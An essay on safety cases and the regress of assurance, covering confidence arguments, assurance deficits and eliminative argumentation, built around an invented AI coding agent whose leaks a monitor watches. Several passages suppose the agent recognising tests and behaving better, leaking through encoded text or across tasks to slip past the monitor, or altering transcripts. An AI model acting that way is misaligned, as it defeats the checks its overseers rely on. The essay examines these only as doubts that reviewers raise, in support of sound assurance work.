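# Confidence arguments and the regress of assurance in safety cases

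## What a safety case is, and how its evidence comes to need evidence

A safety case sets out, step by step and with evidence, why people should believe that a system is safe enough for a stated use in a stated setting. Engineers write safety cases for nuclear plants, aircraft, railways and military equipment, and since about 2024 several AI developers have adopted the idea for their most capable models. "Assurance case" is the broader term for this kind of argument about any critical property, such as security.

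The British nuclear industry formally introduced safety cases in 1965, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). Most industries still usually showed safety by following a code. A regulator specified how to build a system, and an operator who complied had done enough. *A Systematic Approach to Safety Case Management* (Kelly, 2003) connects the move away from codes with disasters such as the Piper Alpha oil platform fire and the Clapham rail crash. Kelly writes that the people responsible had some standards and knew something of the dangers, but had failed to show that they had thought about safety systematically. With a safety case, they must show this. *Assurance 2.0* (2020) dates the demand for an explicit argument to the 1970s, and the practice of organising it around claims to the 1990s.

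A claim is what the safety case's author asserts. Evidence is the test result, analysis or record that the author offers for it, and an inference step is the move from evidence, or from smaller claims, to a claim. Kelly reviewed a number of safety cases and found that authors often neglected the inference steps. They would supply hundreds of pages of failure analysis without explaining how it related to safety. He also insists that a safety case specify the setting, since almost anything is dangerous if misused, and he illustrates this by inviting readers to argue for the safety of a house brick.

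A safety case's top-level claim has to be about an outcome. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) argues that it is not enough to show that a developer followed good practice or used the latest testing methods, and that a system counts as unsafe until the argument persuades someone otherwise. The paper's illustrative case for an advanced AI model requires the yearly probability of the model causing an event that kills a thousand people or more to be below one in ten million.

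Two notations for drawing such arguments are common. In Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), from the University of York, goals are broken down into sub-goals until a piece of evidence can directly support each one. Claims, Arguments, Evidence (CAE), from the London firm Adelard, uses similar boxes and arrows. Rushby (2015) observes in *The Interpretation and Evaluation of Assurance Cases* that CAE puts more stress than GSN on the written justification for each step.

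The developer normally writes the case. Someone else, inside or outside the company, reviews it before it goes to the decision-maker, which might be a board of directors or a regulator. Safety engineers also speak of a "risk owner", the person or body that decides whether to accept the risk left after all the precautions or to spend more on reducing it. In AI these roles are still taking shape. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, proposes making structured safety documentation a condition for continuing any frontier run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model learns from rewards). It describes full safety cases as an "aspirational north star". The same guidelines would have several senior managers review the case, each with the power to veto the run, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 提出前沿 AI 训练安全指导原则*, a Chinese news report. By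 November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reported that the company had introduced safety cases, with an internal advisory group and a committee of its foundation's board above the people who make the determinations. AI safety cases also have no settled form yet. In January 2026 the field still lacked a coherent structure that practitioners could reuse from one kind of model to another, according to *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026).

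### An invented example: the coding agent

Suppose a company wants to deploy an AI coding agent, a program that writes and runs software with little supervision, in its own code base. The example and its figures are invented. The company's safety case has one top claim, that the agent will not leak confidential data unnoticed.

The company offers two pieces of evidence. The first comes from an evaluation, a test, run under set conditions, of what an AI model can do or tends to do. The agent worked through 300 test tasks with access to confidential files and leaked nothing. The second concerns a monitor, another AI system that watches the agent's activity and raises alerts. Staff staged 100 leaks, and the monitor caught 95. Its recall, the share of real problems it flags, appears to be 95 per cent, provided that staged leaks are representative of real ones.

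For a leak to go unnoticed, the agent has to leak and the monitor has to miss it. In the inference step, the company argues that because leaks are rare and the monitor misses about one in twenty, unnoticed leaks must be very rare.

Feakins and colleagues would probably find this case thin. They complain that AI safety cases rely too much on tests of the finished product. They point out that aircraft are safe to fly because of engineering decisions made throughout development, and that test flights without a crash are only a small part of the case for their safety. A fuller case for the coding agent would include records of how its developer trained it and how the company restricted its access. That seems right, but such records would be evidence too, and a reviewer could ask the same questions about them as about the two numbers.

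A reviewer might first ask why the count of zero leaks should be trusted. The company might answer that it drew the 300 tasks from logs of what its engineers really ask for. The reviewer would then want to know whether the logs are representative, since people may ask a new agent for things they never asked of the old tools. The reviewer might also ask how the leaks were counted. If a script searched everything the agent sent out for passages from the confidential files, it would have missed any leak in paraphrase. The company can and should test the script on paraphrases, but the reviewer would then need a reason to trust that test result too.

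With AI, there is the added worry that a model may recognise when it is being tested and behave better as a result. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* reports that OpenAI's guidelines ask developers to track whether models recognise tests, and to set thresholds that block further progress. So the company tracks this and finds few signs of it. It still has to establish whether its method would detect recognition that the agent never wrote down.

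The figure of 95 out of 100 is just as open to question, because staff invented the staged leaks, which therefore resemble the leaks that staff could think of. The company could compare them with real leaks, but it has no record of the ones nobody noticed, which matter most here. The figure may also depend on the agent having written out its intentions. As OpenAI explains, a model that writes out its intention to cheat is easier to monitor than one that leaves it out. OpenAI responds by evaluating how well its monitors can read a model, during training and again before deployment. This is sensible, but it adds another evaluation, whose tasks and count can be questioned in the same way. An agent might also alter the transcripts. OpenAI recommends write-once storage, but a reviewer can then ask who set up the storage.

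These answers are reasonable, but each is itself a claim that rests on evidence, so we can ask why we should trust it too. The regress of assurance is the sequence that results when each reason for trusting evidence needs a further reason to be trusted.

An example in *Assurance 2.0* suggests that asking for evidence about evidence has a practical purpose, even though anybody can go on asking why. A developer wants to rely on a test oracle, the part of a test set-up that decides whether the system passed. The oracle did well on the previous version of the system, but the requirements have since changed a little, and a critic asks how relevant that record is now. The old record covers none of the changed requirements. The Kemeny-Oppenheim measure, a standard measure of evidential strength, compares how probable the evidence is if the claim is true with how probable it is if the claim is false,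 and is near zero when the two probabilities are close. Without further evidence about the oracle and the requirements, the measure here is zero and the record doesn't support the claim. The coding agent would be in the same position if its developer updated the model between the 300 tasks and the launch. A question at the second level can show that a strong-looking result at the first gives no support, so a reviewer who declines to ask it risks accepting an unsupported claim.

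### Three forms of the regress

The questions to the company were of more than one kind, and they need different handling.

Most of them asked for evidence about evidence. The frankest treatment of this is in *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues, 2021), a report that Adelard wrote for Dstl, the British defence laboratory. It provides reusable outlines of safety arguments for vehicles and drones that depend on machine learning. One outline shows how to attach a piece of evidence to a claim. Anyone who holds that the evidence demonstrates the claim must hold both that the evidence purports to demonstrate it and that the evidence is trustworthy. A note on the diagram reads "evidence about evidence could get horribly recursive", and the text beside it explains that the evidence about the evidence needs to be trusted as well.

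Their first remedy is to split "trustworthy" into attributes such as relevant, consistent, traceable and reliable, which an author can support by pointing to a good process, competent people, adequate security and version-tracking tools. This gives the reviewer something definite to check, but it multiplies the claims. Where many parts of a case depend on the same reasons for trust, they also suggest moving those reasons under a separate top-level claim, which saves work but leaves the chain of supporting evidence just as long. In the coding-agent case, the evaluation and the monitor trial might share one store of transcripts. A single argument about the store would then serve both, though a mistake in it would damage both.

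The last remedy does shorten the regress. Any claim that an author ties directly to evidence should be an "agreed fact", and the author should state any inference beyond that fact in the case. For example, the company could treat "The script flagged no leak in 300 transcripts" as an agreed fact, but it would have to explain how it gets from there to "The agent does not leak". This is good discipline, but Bloomfield and colleagues do not argue that an agreed fact is the right place to stop, and what people will agree on depends on who is involved. Rushby proposes a similar stopping place. An assessor weighs all the evidence for a low-level claim and treats the claim as a "settled fact" once the evidence passes a threshold. Someone has to set the threshold, which can vary with the risk.

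Other questions are about the support for an inference step. The international standard on assurance cases, ISO/IEC 15026, treats an inference as a step from premises to a conclusion in a specified context. *Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles* (2024) explains that confidence in the conclusion then depends on both the premises and the validity of the step. So the company's argument could fail even if both its numbers were correct. It assumes that the monitor misses the agent's own leaks about as often as it misses staged ones. If the agent leaks mostly through encoded text, and the monitor is worst at catching encoded text, then one in twenty is the wrong figure to use, even if the staff ran the trial honestly.

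In CAE, a side claim justifies the move from the smaller claims or the evidence to the larger claim. Bloomfield and colleagues often leave side claims out of their outlines for brevity, but say that a real case would need to state and justify them. That justification is also an argument, with inference steps of its own. Lewis Carroll made a famous puzzle out of a purely logical version of this problem in 1895. In AI, the step from evidence to claim is sometimes missing. Feakins and colleagues found a published framework in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of novel cyberattack rests directly on evidence, even though that claim is not an agreed fact.

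Rushby proposes that every step from smaller claims to a larger one should be deductive, so that if the smaller claims are true, the larger one must be too. The company could do this by claiming that the monitor will catch every leak the agent produces. It would then follow, without further evidence, that no leak will go unnoticed. But the test results would have to support a much stronger claim about the monitor, and catching 95 of 100 staged leaks clearly doesn't. This moves the difficulty to the link between evidence and claim, which is where Rushby wants all the uncertainty, because reviewers can then see what they are judging. He calls the proposal radical and leaves open whether it is feasible in practice.

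The regress takes its remaining form when a reviewer raises a specific doubt and the company answers it. Such a doubt is called a defeater, and it can be about a claim, a piece of evidence or an inference step. Bloomfield and colleagues distinguish rebutting defeaters, which are reasons to think the claim false, from undercutting ones, which only give a reason for doubting it. Finding a customer's password in something the agent published would be a rebutting defeater, while noticing that the test tasks look artificial would be an undercutting one. Say the company rewrites the tasks to look like ordinary work, runs them again, and still finds no leaks. The reviewer then learns that a language model did the rewriting, and doubts the new result too because the agent might recognise the model's style.

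Bloomfield and colleagues mention defeaters that are themselves defeated, mainly as an unsolved problem of how to draw them. They also sketch a "confidence calculation" that takes an initial confidence in a claim and the doubts about it, and produces a revised figure. The calculation needs a side claim to justify its method, so answering doubts again requires support for an inference step. They expect that in many situations the calculation will be only a judgement that the doubts are no longer significant.

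Unlike the other forms, this one needs an objector. Evidence must be trusted, and an inference step needs support, even if nobody has read the case. In practice, an exchange of doubts and answers ends when the reviewers have no more objections, which depends on the reviewers as much as on the system. Rushby recommends searching deliberately for defeaters, much as engineers search for hazards, but his largest worry is that few people will look for them in a case written for a single system.

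### Going on, going round, or stopping

Philosophers have long known that a chain of reasons like this can end up in only three ways. This observation is usually called Agrippa's trilemma, after an ancient sceptic. Some philosophers have defended each of the three.

The chain can go on forever, because there is always another test to run. The company tests the agent, then the script that scored the agent, then the paraphrases it used to test the script.

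This support can be circular, as when the company trusts the evaluation because the monitor raised no alert during the 300 tasks, and trusts the monitor because the evaluation found that the agent was hiding nothing. Other circles can be harder to spot. Rushby considers a rule under which a reader would interpret each claim in a step by assuming that all the others in that step are true, but notes that this could lead to circularity. He fixes this by letting the reader assume only the claims that come earlier.

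The chain can also stop at a claim that people accept without asking for further support. For example, the company's board accepts that the storage works as the supplier described, or the developer and the reviewers agree that the script flagged nothing in 300 transcripts.

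## Confidence arguments kept apart from the safety argument

If a company answers every question about its evidence inside the safety case, the case soon becomes too long to follow. *A New Approach to Creating Clear Safety Arguments* (Hawkins, Kelly and colleagues, 2011) proposes moving the answers into a second argument. The safety argument contains only claims about the system and its parts, and each claim must help explain how the developer controls some hazard. The confidence argument gives the reasons for trusting the safety argument's evidence, context and inference steps. For the coding agent, "The monitor caught 95 of 100 staged leaks" stays in the safety argument, while the qualifications of the staff who staged the leaks go into the confidence argument.

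Without a separate confidence argument, safety case writers included anything that might bear on safety. Arguments rambled on "ad infinitum", so neither writers nor reviewers noticed when a necessary piece was missing. In *Gaining Confidence in Goal-based Safety Cases*, Mayo, Weaver and Kelly (2006) observe an opposite problem, that certifiers often left implicit how certain they were that a system met its requirements. A separate confidence argument is meant to fix both problems by keeping the main argument free of excess material and making someone write down the reasons for trust.

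Hawkins and colleagues report clearer arguments and a smaller core safety argument, but they call their experience preliminary and give no figures. The Safety-Critical Systems Club, a British association, still added the idea to the notation's official rules in its *Goal Structuring Notation Community Standard* (2021).

### Claim points and assurance deficits

An author connects the two arguments by drawing small black squares on the links in the diagram of the safety argument. Each square, called an assurance claim point, marks an undefended assertion in the safety argument and refers the reader to the part of the confidence argument that supports it.

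There are three kinds of asserted link. An asserted inference links a claim to the smaller claims that support it, such as the company's step from "leaks are rare" and "the monitor misses few of them" to "no leak will go unnoticed". An asserted context links the argument to background information it relies on, such as the company's list of confidential files. If that list omits the customer database, leaks from the database won't be counted. An asserted solution ("solution" is GSN's word for evidence) links a piece of evidence to the claim it supports, such as the 300 clean test tasks to the claim that leaks are rare.

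Graydon, one of the four authors, later gave up the claim point for context. In *Towards a Clearer Understanding of Context* (2014), he points out that GSN's rules forbid using context to support a claim. He imagines two people reviewing different parts of a large case. One takes the list of hazards as an explanation of what "hazard" means and sees nothing to check. The other takes it as an assertion that the list is complete and assumes a colleague has checked it. The system could then go into service with a serious hazard that nobody has addressed. Graydon would use context only to define terms, and would state "the list is complete" as an ordinary claim in the safety argument. This seems right, although it returns to the safety argument some of the material that the split removed. The 2021 standard still allows claim points on context.

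At each claim point, the author has to show that there are grounds for believing the assertion, that the author has identified the remaining uncertainties, and that those uncertainties are too small to cause concern. Hawkins and colleagues call any gap in knowledge that prevents complete confidence an assurance deficit. A deficit is weaker than a rebutting defeater because it gives no reason to think the claim false. An example is not knowing whether a program contains an infinite loop because nobody has analysed the paths through it.

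An author can defend leaving a deficit in place by arguing that contrary evidence is unlikely to exist, or that the rest of the safety argument would still hold if it did. The method's diagram requires at least one of these arguments.

For evidence, a safety case author must argue separately that it is trustworthy and that it is appropriate. Trustworthy evidence is free from flaws, so a test result is what it appears to be. Appropriate evidence is relevant to the claim it supports. Hawkins and colleagues think trustworthiness is generally easier to argue. Graydon complains that they give no testable definition of either word. The 2021 standard does at least specify that trustworthiness is a property of the evidence and appropriateness is a property of the link between the evidence and the claim. A set of transcripts can therefore be trustworthy whatever the claim, but appropriate for only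 some claims.

### The confidence argument for zero leaks in 300 tasks

The coding agent leaked nothing in 300 test tasks. What follows is a confidence argument for that result, with invented details.

The company first has to state exactly which claim the result supports. Hawkins and Kelly, in *A Structured Approach to Selecting and Justifying Software Safety Evidence*, argue that evidence can be sufficient only relative to a specific claim. No number of tasks without a leak could establish that the agent never leaks. An agent that leaked in one task out of a hundred would still have about a one in twenty chance of completing 300 independent tasks without a leak. So the company instead claims that the agent leaks in fewer than one task in a hundred.

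To show that the result is trustworthy, the company describes how it counted leaks. A script searched all 300 transcripts and found none. Staff then planted 40 leaks in copies of the transcripts, 20 word for word and 20 paraphrased. The script found all the exact copies but only 13 of the paraphrases. Because the script alone was not good enough, two engineers read every original transcript and also found no leaks. Build records show that the version tested is the version the company will deploy.

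To show that the result is appropriate, the company explains that it drew the tasks at random from six months of its engineers' requests to older tools. The agent had the same files, tools and permissions in the tests as it will have at work.

Next, the company has to argue that it has found the deficits. Hawkins and colleagues list ways in which software testing can mislead, and the company uses them as a checklist: badly chosen test cases, poor coverage, a faulty test oracle, testers who depart from the procedure, the wrong version, and results corrupted before analysis. The company adds the possibility that the agent recognised the tests, and after working through the list it is left with four deficits.

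| What the company does not know | Why contrary evidence is unlikely | Why the safety case could bear it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the agent sent out encoded data that the script and both readers missed (trustworthiness) | A third engineer decoded every odd-looking string in 50 transcripts and found only harmless program files | The monitor also looks for encoded text, though not very well |
| Whether the transcripts record everything the agent sent (trustworthiness) | Network logs matched the transcripts in all 30 tasks that staff compared | It could not, since the monitor reads the same transcripts |
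| Whether engineers will ask the agent for new kinds of work (appropriateness) | No argument: they almost certainly will | For three months the company will allow only the kinds of task it tested |
| Whether the agent recognised the tests and behaved better (appropriateness) | The agent mentioned being tested in only two transcripts | It could not, since the count would then say little about real work |

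The last row is the weak one, because the company relies entirely on the agent having written down any suspicion that it was in a test. Hawkins and colleagues allow four responses to a deficit: changing the system's design, changing how people operate it, adding to the safety argument, or gathering more evidence for the confidence argument. In the third row, the company has already changed how people will operate the agent. For the fourth row, it could change the design and block the agent from sending anything outside the company's network. A leak would then also have to get past the block, and the safety case would depend much less on whether the agent behaves the same way in tests and at work.

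Even if a reviewer accepts all of this, the top claim is still unsupported. If the agent leaks in just under one task in a hundred and the monitor misses one leak in twenty, nearly one task in 2,000 could produce an unnoticed leak. At a thousand tasks a day, that is about one every two days. The weakness is at a different claim point, the asserted inference from the two smaller claims to the top one, so more work on the transcripts would not fix it. The company would have to test far more tasks, find a better monitor or make a weaker claim.

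Hawkins and colleagues also ask authors to look across the claim points for deficits that several lines of argument share. For example, if the same staff invented both the leaks planted in the transcripts and the leaks staged for the monitor, both trials would omit any kind of leak the staff did not think of.

### Where the regress returns

The confidence argument for a single number now rests on planted leaks, two readers, build records, network logs and a random draw, each of which the author has linked to a claim as evidence. The trial with the planted leaks is a good guide to how well the script performs only if the staff's paraphrases resemble the agent's. A reviewer could draw a black square on the link between that trial and its claim too, and ask for an argument.

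The method multiplies claims quickly, since the template for one piece of evidence contains nine before the author lists any deficits. The 2021 standard describes a claim point as marking an assertion in the "risk argument", its name for the safety argument, so it does not call for a second layer of squares on the confidence argument. This keeps the diagrams manageable, but it is no reason to think that the confidence argument needs less support than the safety argument. The standard also forbids loops in a diagram, which rules out circular support.

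Hawkins and colleagues acknowledge that in many cases one could "go on forever generating additional evidence". Their main example is a hypothetical insulin pump, whose safety argument relies on a document describing the pump's design. They consider whether the word processor might have corrupted the document. They answer that nobody has reported such faults, and that tests of the finished pump would reveal an error in the document anyway. They don't go on to ask how reliably people report faults in word processors, and most readers will accept their stopping there.

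They offer two rules for stopping. Under one, an author can stop adding grounds for an assertion once "no reasonable observer would deny" that the evidence counts in its favour. This resembles the "agreed fact" of Bloomfield and colleagues. The rule is easy to satisfy, since even a reviewer who suspects that the agent recognised most of the tests would grant that 300 clean tasks are better than 299 clean tasks and a leak. Meeting it means that a branch of the argument may end there, but not that the support is strong enough.

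Under the other, more important rule, an author may leave a deficit in place if the effort already spent on it is in proportion to its risk. To assess that risk, experts judge how likely the assertion is to be false and how much damage this would do to the safety argument. Safety engineers already treat physical hazards this way, reducing a risk until further reduction is no longer reasonably practicable.

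This gives a reason for treating doubts differently. The word processor is unlikely to have corrupted the document, and the tests would catch the error, so the author can stop investigating that doubt. Test recognition is harder to dismiss and could undo the whole result, so the company should keep working on it. But the estimates used in the rule are claims too. The confidence argument was supposed to help settle how likely the assertion is to be false, but an expert ultimately has to judge this. If the expert is overconfident, the company stops too early, and applying the rule doesn't reveal the mistake.

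The rule tells people how to divide their effort given what they already believe, but it doesn't justify those beliefs. It works well where experts have a long record to go on, as they do with word processors. Nobody has a comparable record for whether a new agent recognises tests. For such an agent, the more useful part of the method is probably the option of changing the system, since the network block makes the safety case depend less on whether the agent recognises tests, which the company can't determine.

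### Achilles and the Tortoise

A stubborn reviewer could accept every piece of evidence and still ask why anything follows from it. This is the subject of Lewis Carroll's short dialogue of 1895, *What the Tortoise Said to Achilles*. Achilles presents the Tortoise with an argument from geometry:

- A: If two things are each equal to a third, they are equal to one another.
- B: Two sides of a certain triangle are each equal to some third thing.
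- Z: Those two sides are equal to one another.

The Tortoise accepts A and B but not Z. Achilles therefore asks it to accept proposition C, that if A and B are true, Z must be true. The Tortoise accepts C but asks why it should now accept Z. Achilles then needs proposition D, that if A, B and C are true, Z must be true, and then another. By the end of the dialogue he has recorded about a thousand steps, and the Tortoise expects several million more.

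The usual reply is that a rule of inference is something people use, and that Achilles was wrong to add it to the premises. Plumer (2018), in *Informal Logic's Infinite Regress*, traces this reply to Bertrand Russell and Gilbert Ryle. Someone who has grasped the rule can infer Z from A and B, and writing the rule down as C only gives them another premise.

Plumer extends the point to everyday arguments. It is up to the person assessing an argument to judge whether its premises are relevant, acceptable and sufficient, and an author who adds "and these premises are sufficient" is only praising the argument. On this view, Hawkins and colleagues were right to keep judgements about the safety argument out of the argument itself.

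Simchen is not satisfied with the reply. In *Rules and Self-Citation*, he argues that the distinction between accepting a rule as a guide to action and accepting it merely as true does not settle the matter. He would treat rules as representations of behaviour that people use for various purposes. This dispute matters little to a safety case, because no reviewer doubts the inference that the Tortoise refuses to make.

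*Lewis Carroll* (Rapaport, 2010), a short note on the puzzle, reports the view of a philosopher named Wisdom that further argument cannot justify a rule of logic such as Achilles', but a truth table can, by showing that the rule never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. No truth table can justify the company's step from 300 clean tasks to "The agent leaks in fewer than one task in a hundred". The count could be correct and the conclusion false, either by chance or because the tasks were unlike real work.

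The reply to Carroll therefore helps the company only a little. The company need not add the premise that its evidence supports its claim, and a reviewer who demands it has made the Tortoise's mistake. But a reviewer may still ask whether the tasks resemble real work. Carroll's C adds no information about triangles to A and B, whereas "the tasks resemble real work" is a further claim about the world that may be false. When the inference is inductive, the regress of assurance consists of questions like this one, so a point about logic can't end it.

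Adding the missing premise can also mislead. Plumer notes that any argument becomes deductively valid once its author adds "if the premises are true, so is the conclusion". The company could add "If the agent leaks nothing in 300 tasks, it leaks in fewer than one task in a hundred", and its argument would look conclusive without any new evidence. Rushby's proposal that steps between claims should be deductive carries the same risk, unless someone also argues for the added premise, which is where the doubt now lies.

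### Justifying each step where it stands

*Modular Assurance of Complex Systems Using Contract-Based Design Principles*, from the Norwegian assurance firm DNV, rejects the separate confidence argument. It holds that such an argument would add nothing once the author has justified every inference and the reader has good grounds to trust those justifications and the premises. In a GSN diagram, each justification goes in an oval beside the inference it supports. The company would use an oval beside its result to explain that it drew the 300 tasks at random from its engineers' requests.

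To keep such cases short, the paper advises building each step on an established method. The justification explains why the method suits the case, but the case does not argue for the method itself. The method's results serve as evidence.

They also divide the case into modules, using contracts between components. A contract states what a component guarantees if certain assumptions about its surroundings hold. The coding agent's monitor might guarantee to catch nine leaks in ten, assuming it receives complete transcripts. The storage system might guarantee complete transcripts. A separate small module argues that the storage system's guarantee satisfies the monitor's assumption. If the company changes its storage supplier, it has to redo the storage module and this connecting module, but not the monitor's module. With one large confidence argument, someone would have to search all of it for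 anything that depended on the old storage.

The regress remains, because a reviewer can still ask why they should believe the justification in the oval. The DNV authors stop at expertise. They trust the analysis of the contracts because competent specialists have verified it, and they rely on methods that are well established in those specialists' fields. This is a reasonable place to stop for a ship's hull. Methods for checking whether an AI agent behaves the same way in tests and in use are much newer, so citing one gives less reason to believe the justification.

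The oval also has a practical drawback. Hafver, McGeorge and colleagues (2025), in *Propagating knowledge strength through assurance arguments using three-valued logic*, note that GSN has no official way to expand a justification into its own argument. They use CAE instead, because it lets an author support side claims like any other claim. They also add a rule that if the justification for a step is false or uncertain, the conclusion is uncertain, however good the evidence.

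Their example is a machine-learning tool that finds cracks in photographs. The tool matches human experts on the same set of test images, and the authors treat that result as solid. But experts might find more cracks when they inspect a structure in person, and nobody has settled whether they do, so the claim that the tool is as good as a physical inspection is uncertain. Likewise, nobody disputes the coding agent's count of zero leaks, but the claim that it leaks in fewer than one task in a hundred is uncertain as long as nobody knows whether it recognized the tests.

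Hafver and colleagues think a safety case should not be accepted while any uncertainty remains, although they let its author assume claims that can be enforced or reliably checked. They are stricter than Hawkins and colleagues, who let experts tolerate an assurance deficit depending on its risk. Nobody has yet tested the three-valued method on a real case, according to its authors.

Justifying each step in place prevents a reviewer from approving a step without seeing the reason for it. When the two arguments are separate, a busy reader may go through the safety argument and never open the confidence argument. The confidence argument may also have gaps, since Hawkins and colleagues accept that people writing large cases will have to choose which assertions to cover, starting with those that reduce risk most.

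The modular design is worse at exposing weaknesses that several parts of a case share. The planted leaks belong to the module on the evaluation and the staged leaks to the module on the monitor, and two teams might write these modules separately. Neither contract would include the fact that the same people invented both sets of leaks. A company that justifies its steps in place would still need a short separate argument about what those steps have in common.

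## Eliminative argumentation: confidence by removing doubts

Much of the company's confidence argument for its zero leaks dealt with ways the count could be misleading, such as leaks in encoded text that nobody spotted. Eliminative argumentation builds the entire case this way. An author lists the reasons a claim might fail and removes them one by one, and the claim is supported only to the extent that they have been removed. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (2024) calls this a "contrary approach to assurance". The case argues against every reason its top claim could be false, whereas an ordinary safety case argues that the claim is true.

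### Favourable cases and varied conditions

Under enumerative induction, support for a claim grows with the number of favourable cases, so 600 clean tasks are better than 300. Eliminative induction bases support on removing reasons for doubt, so another clean task adds support only if it helps to remove one.

*Defining Baconian Probability for Use in Assurance Argumentation* (Graydon, 2016) traces eliminative induction to a book that Francis Bacon published in 1620. Bacon wanted a scientist studying what gives rise to heat to draw up three tables: cases where heat occurs, such as sunlight at noon; similar cases where it doesn't; and cases where the amount of heat varies. The right answer has to be present whenever heat is present, absent whenever it is absent, and increase and decrease with it, so a single counterexample rules a candidate out. Bacon had a low opinion of people who drew conclusions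 from positive cases alone. He planned to define his own method more precisely in a later volume, but never did.

The philosopher L. Jonathan Cohen defined Baconian probability in work from 1970 onwards. One of his examples is von Frisch's work on whether bees can tell colours apart. Von Frisch put sugar on a piece of blue cardboard and watched whether bees came back to it. Returning bees might have been recognising the shape or the smell, so he varied those too. In Cohen's scheme, researchers in a field keep a list of such variables, with the ones most likely to overturn a hypothesis at the top. Each test changes the next variable on the list along with all the earlier ones. A hypothesis that passes the first i of n tests has a Baconian probability of i|n, read as "i out of n".

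A hypothesis earns a higher grade by passing tests under more varied conditions. Repeating a test can expose a mistake and lower the grade, but it can't raise the grade, because it doesn't show how the hypothesis does in a new kind of circumstance. Cohen kept these grades separate from ordinary statistics, where a larger sample gives a firmer estimate. Suppose the company doubled its 300 tasks to 600 of the same kinds and still found no leaks. It could then claim fewer than one leak in 200 tasks, rather than one in 100, with the same assurance, but it would know no more about how the agent behaves on new kinds of work.

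### Three kinds of defeater

In *Toward a Theory of Assurance Case Confidence* (2012), Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein of Carnegie Mellon University's Software Engineering Institute combined Cohen's idea with philosophical work on arguments that new information can overturn. They write an inference step as "if E, then usually C, unless R, S, T, …", where E is the evidence, C is the claim and R, S and T are defeaters. They leave the list of defeaters open because nobody ever knows all the exceptions.

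Their example, taken from the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, is the argument that Harry is a British citizen because he was born in Bermuda. A rebutting defeater attacks the claim. If Harry has renounced his citizenship, he isn't British, wherever he was born. An undermining defeater attacks the evidence, for example if Harry was actually born in London. An undercutting defeater attacks the inference step. If both of Harry's parents were foreigners who had not legally settled in Bermuda, his birth there did not make him British, although he might have become a citizen later by living in the United Kingdom.

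An undermining or undercutting defeater can therefore be true even when the claim is true. Goodenough and colleagues accept this because they want to know whether the argument gives anyone a reason to believe the claim, and an argument from Harry's birthplace gives none if the stated birthplace is wrong.

The philosopher John Pollock distinguished two kinds of defeater, rebutting and undercutting. Goodenough and colleagues add a third, undermining, which they take from Henry Prakken, a researcher on argumentation. The extra category is useful because faulty evidence and a faulty inference step call for different repairs. If the script miscounted the agent's leaks, the company can count again. If the count is right but the tasks were unlike real work, the company needs different tasks. *Integrating confidence and assurance arguments* splits undercutting defeaters into three, making five kinds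 in all. Sorting doubts more finely may help an author think of them, but it does not make them easier to remove.

### How an author builds the argument

Goodenough, Weinstock and Klein's *Eliminative Induction* applies the method to the keypad of a medical device. One claim is that the key markings are unambiguous. The person building the argument asks what would show this to be false and identifies two possibilities: experts might find an ambiguity when they review the design, or users might make mistakes because they misread a key. Both go into the diagram as rebutting defeaters, each beginning with "Unless".

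To answer the first doubt, the author cites a design review that found no ambiguities. This evidence can also be doubted. One objection is that the experts reviewed an old design. This is an undermining defeater, a type that always begins with "But". The author also has to write out the inference step, "If results of a review reveal no ambiguities, keypad markings are unambiguous". An undercutting defeater for this step is that the review was a poor one. The author answers that the reviewers followed accepted practice.

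The author responds to the possibility of user mistakes with logs that show none. But the logs might be inaccurate, there might have been too few trials, or the users or conditions might have been atypical.

Only doubts at or nearest the ends of the branches count towards the score, because they replace the more general doubts above them. The keypad diagram has six such doubts. The author has removed four, leaving the possibilities that the users were untypical and that the conditions were untypical, so the claim scores 4|6. The score can't be simplified like a fraction because, as Goodenough and colleagues explain, 2|4 means that two doubts remain, while 1|2 means that one does.

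In this method, a successful test adds no confidence until the author states which doubt it removes. This requirement is a good remedy for the unexplained failure analysis that Kelly found in the cases he reviewed.

A branch ends in a shaded circle when the author thinks no further doubt about it is credible. Graydon reports that by 2015 the method had separate marks for different endings. "OK" on an inference step meant it was true by definition and so had no exceptions, while "assumed OK" meant the author had reached a point where "positing a new doubt seems unproductive". The marks changed again in *Incremental Assurance Through Eliminative Argumentation* (2023), where Diemert, Goodenough and colleagues write "OK" beside evidence they accept without further doubt and "Res" beside a residual doubt, which they have not removed but accept as a risk. "Res" seems the most useful of these marks,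 because whoever accepts the risk can see exactly what they are accepting.

Reviewers can challenge any of the marks. They may also question an author's reasons for removing a doubt, which produces defeaters that attack other defeaters.

Goodenough and colleagues agree that one could go on raising doubts "ad infinitum", and that this disturbs most people when they first meet the method. They reply that everyone who accepts a safety case stops raising doubts somewhere, and that their diagrams at least make the stopping places visible. They are right, and this is an advantage over a case that ends at a test report with no comment, but showing where an argument stops doesn't justify stopping there rather than elsewhere.

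### From two of three to two of seven

Suppose the company uses the method to argue that its monitor catches at least eight in ten leaks of every form. The evidence is the trial in which the monitor caught 95 of 100 staged leaks. The company lists three doubts and removes two. A careful reviewer then spends a week on the case and finds four more, none of which the company has looked into. The details are invented.

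| Doubt | Kind | Raised by | State |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unless the monitor misses more than two in ten leaks in paraphrase | Rebutting | Company | Removed: 40 of the staged leaks were paraphrases, and the monitor caught 37 |
| But the company has changed the monitor since the trial | Undermining | Company | Removed: build records show the same version |
| Unless the agent's own leaks are unlike the ones that staff staged | Undercutting | Company | Remains |
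| Unless the monitor misses more than two in ten leaks in encoded text | Rebutting | Reviewer | Remains |
| Unless the monitor misses more than two in ten leaks that the agent spreads over several tasks | Rebutting | Reviewer | Remains |
| But some of the 95 alerts were about something other than the leak | Undermining | Reviewer | Remains |
| Unless the monitor skips transcripts when the agent is busy | Undercutting | Reviewer | Remains |

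The score has gone from 2|3 to 2|7, although the monitor is as good as it was a week ago. Should the company be less confident because someone looked harder for doubts?

To some extent it should. Anyone who read 2|3 as "nearly finished" has learned that the company was relying on several things it had never checked. But a reader who knew that only the company's own staff had looked for doubts would have expected more to turn up, and so has less reason to change their mind. It would also be a mistake to prefer another company's identical monitor because its score is still 2|3, since that company's reviewer may have looked less hard for doubts.

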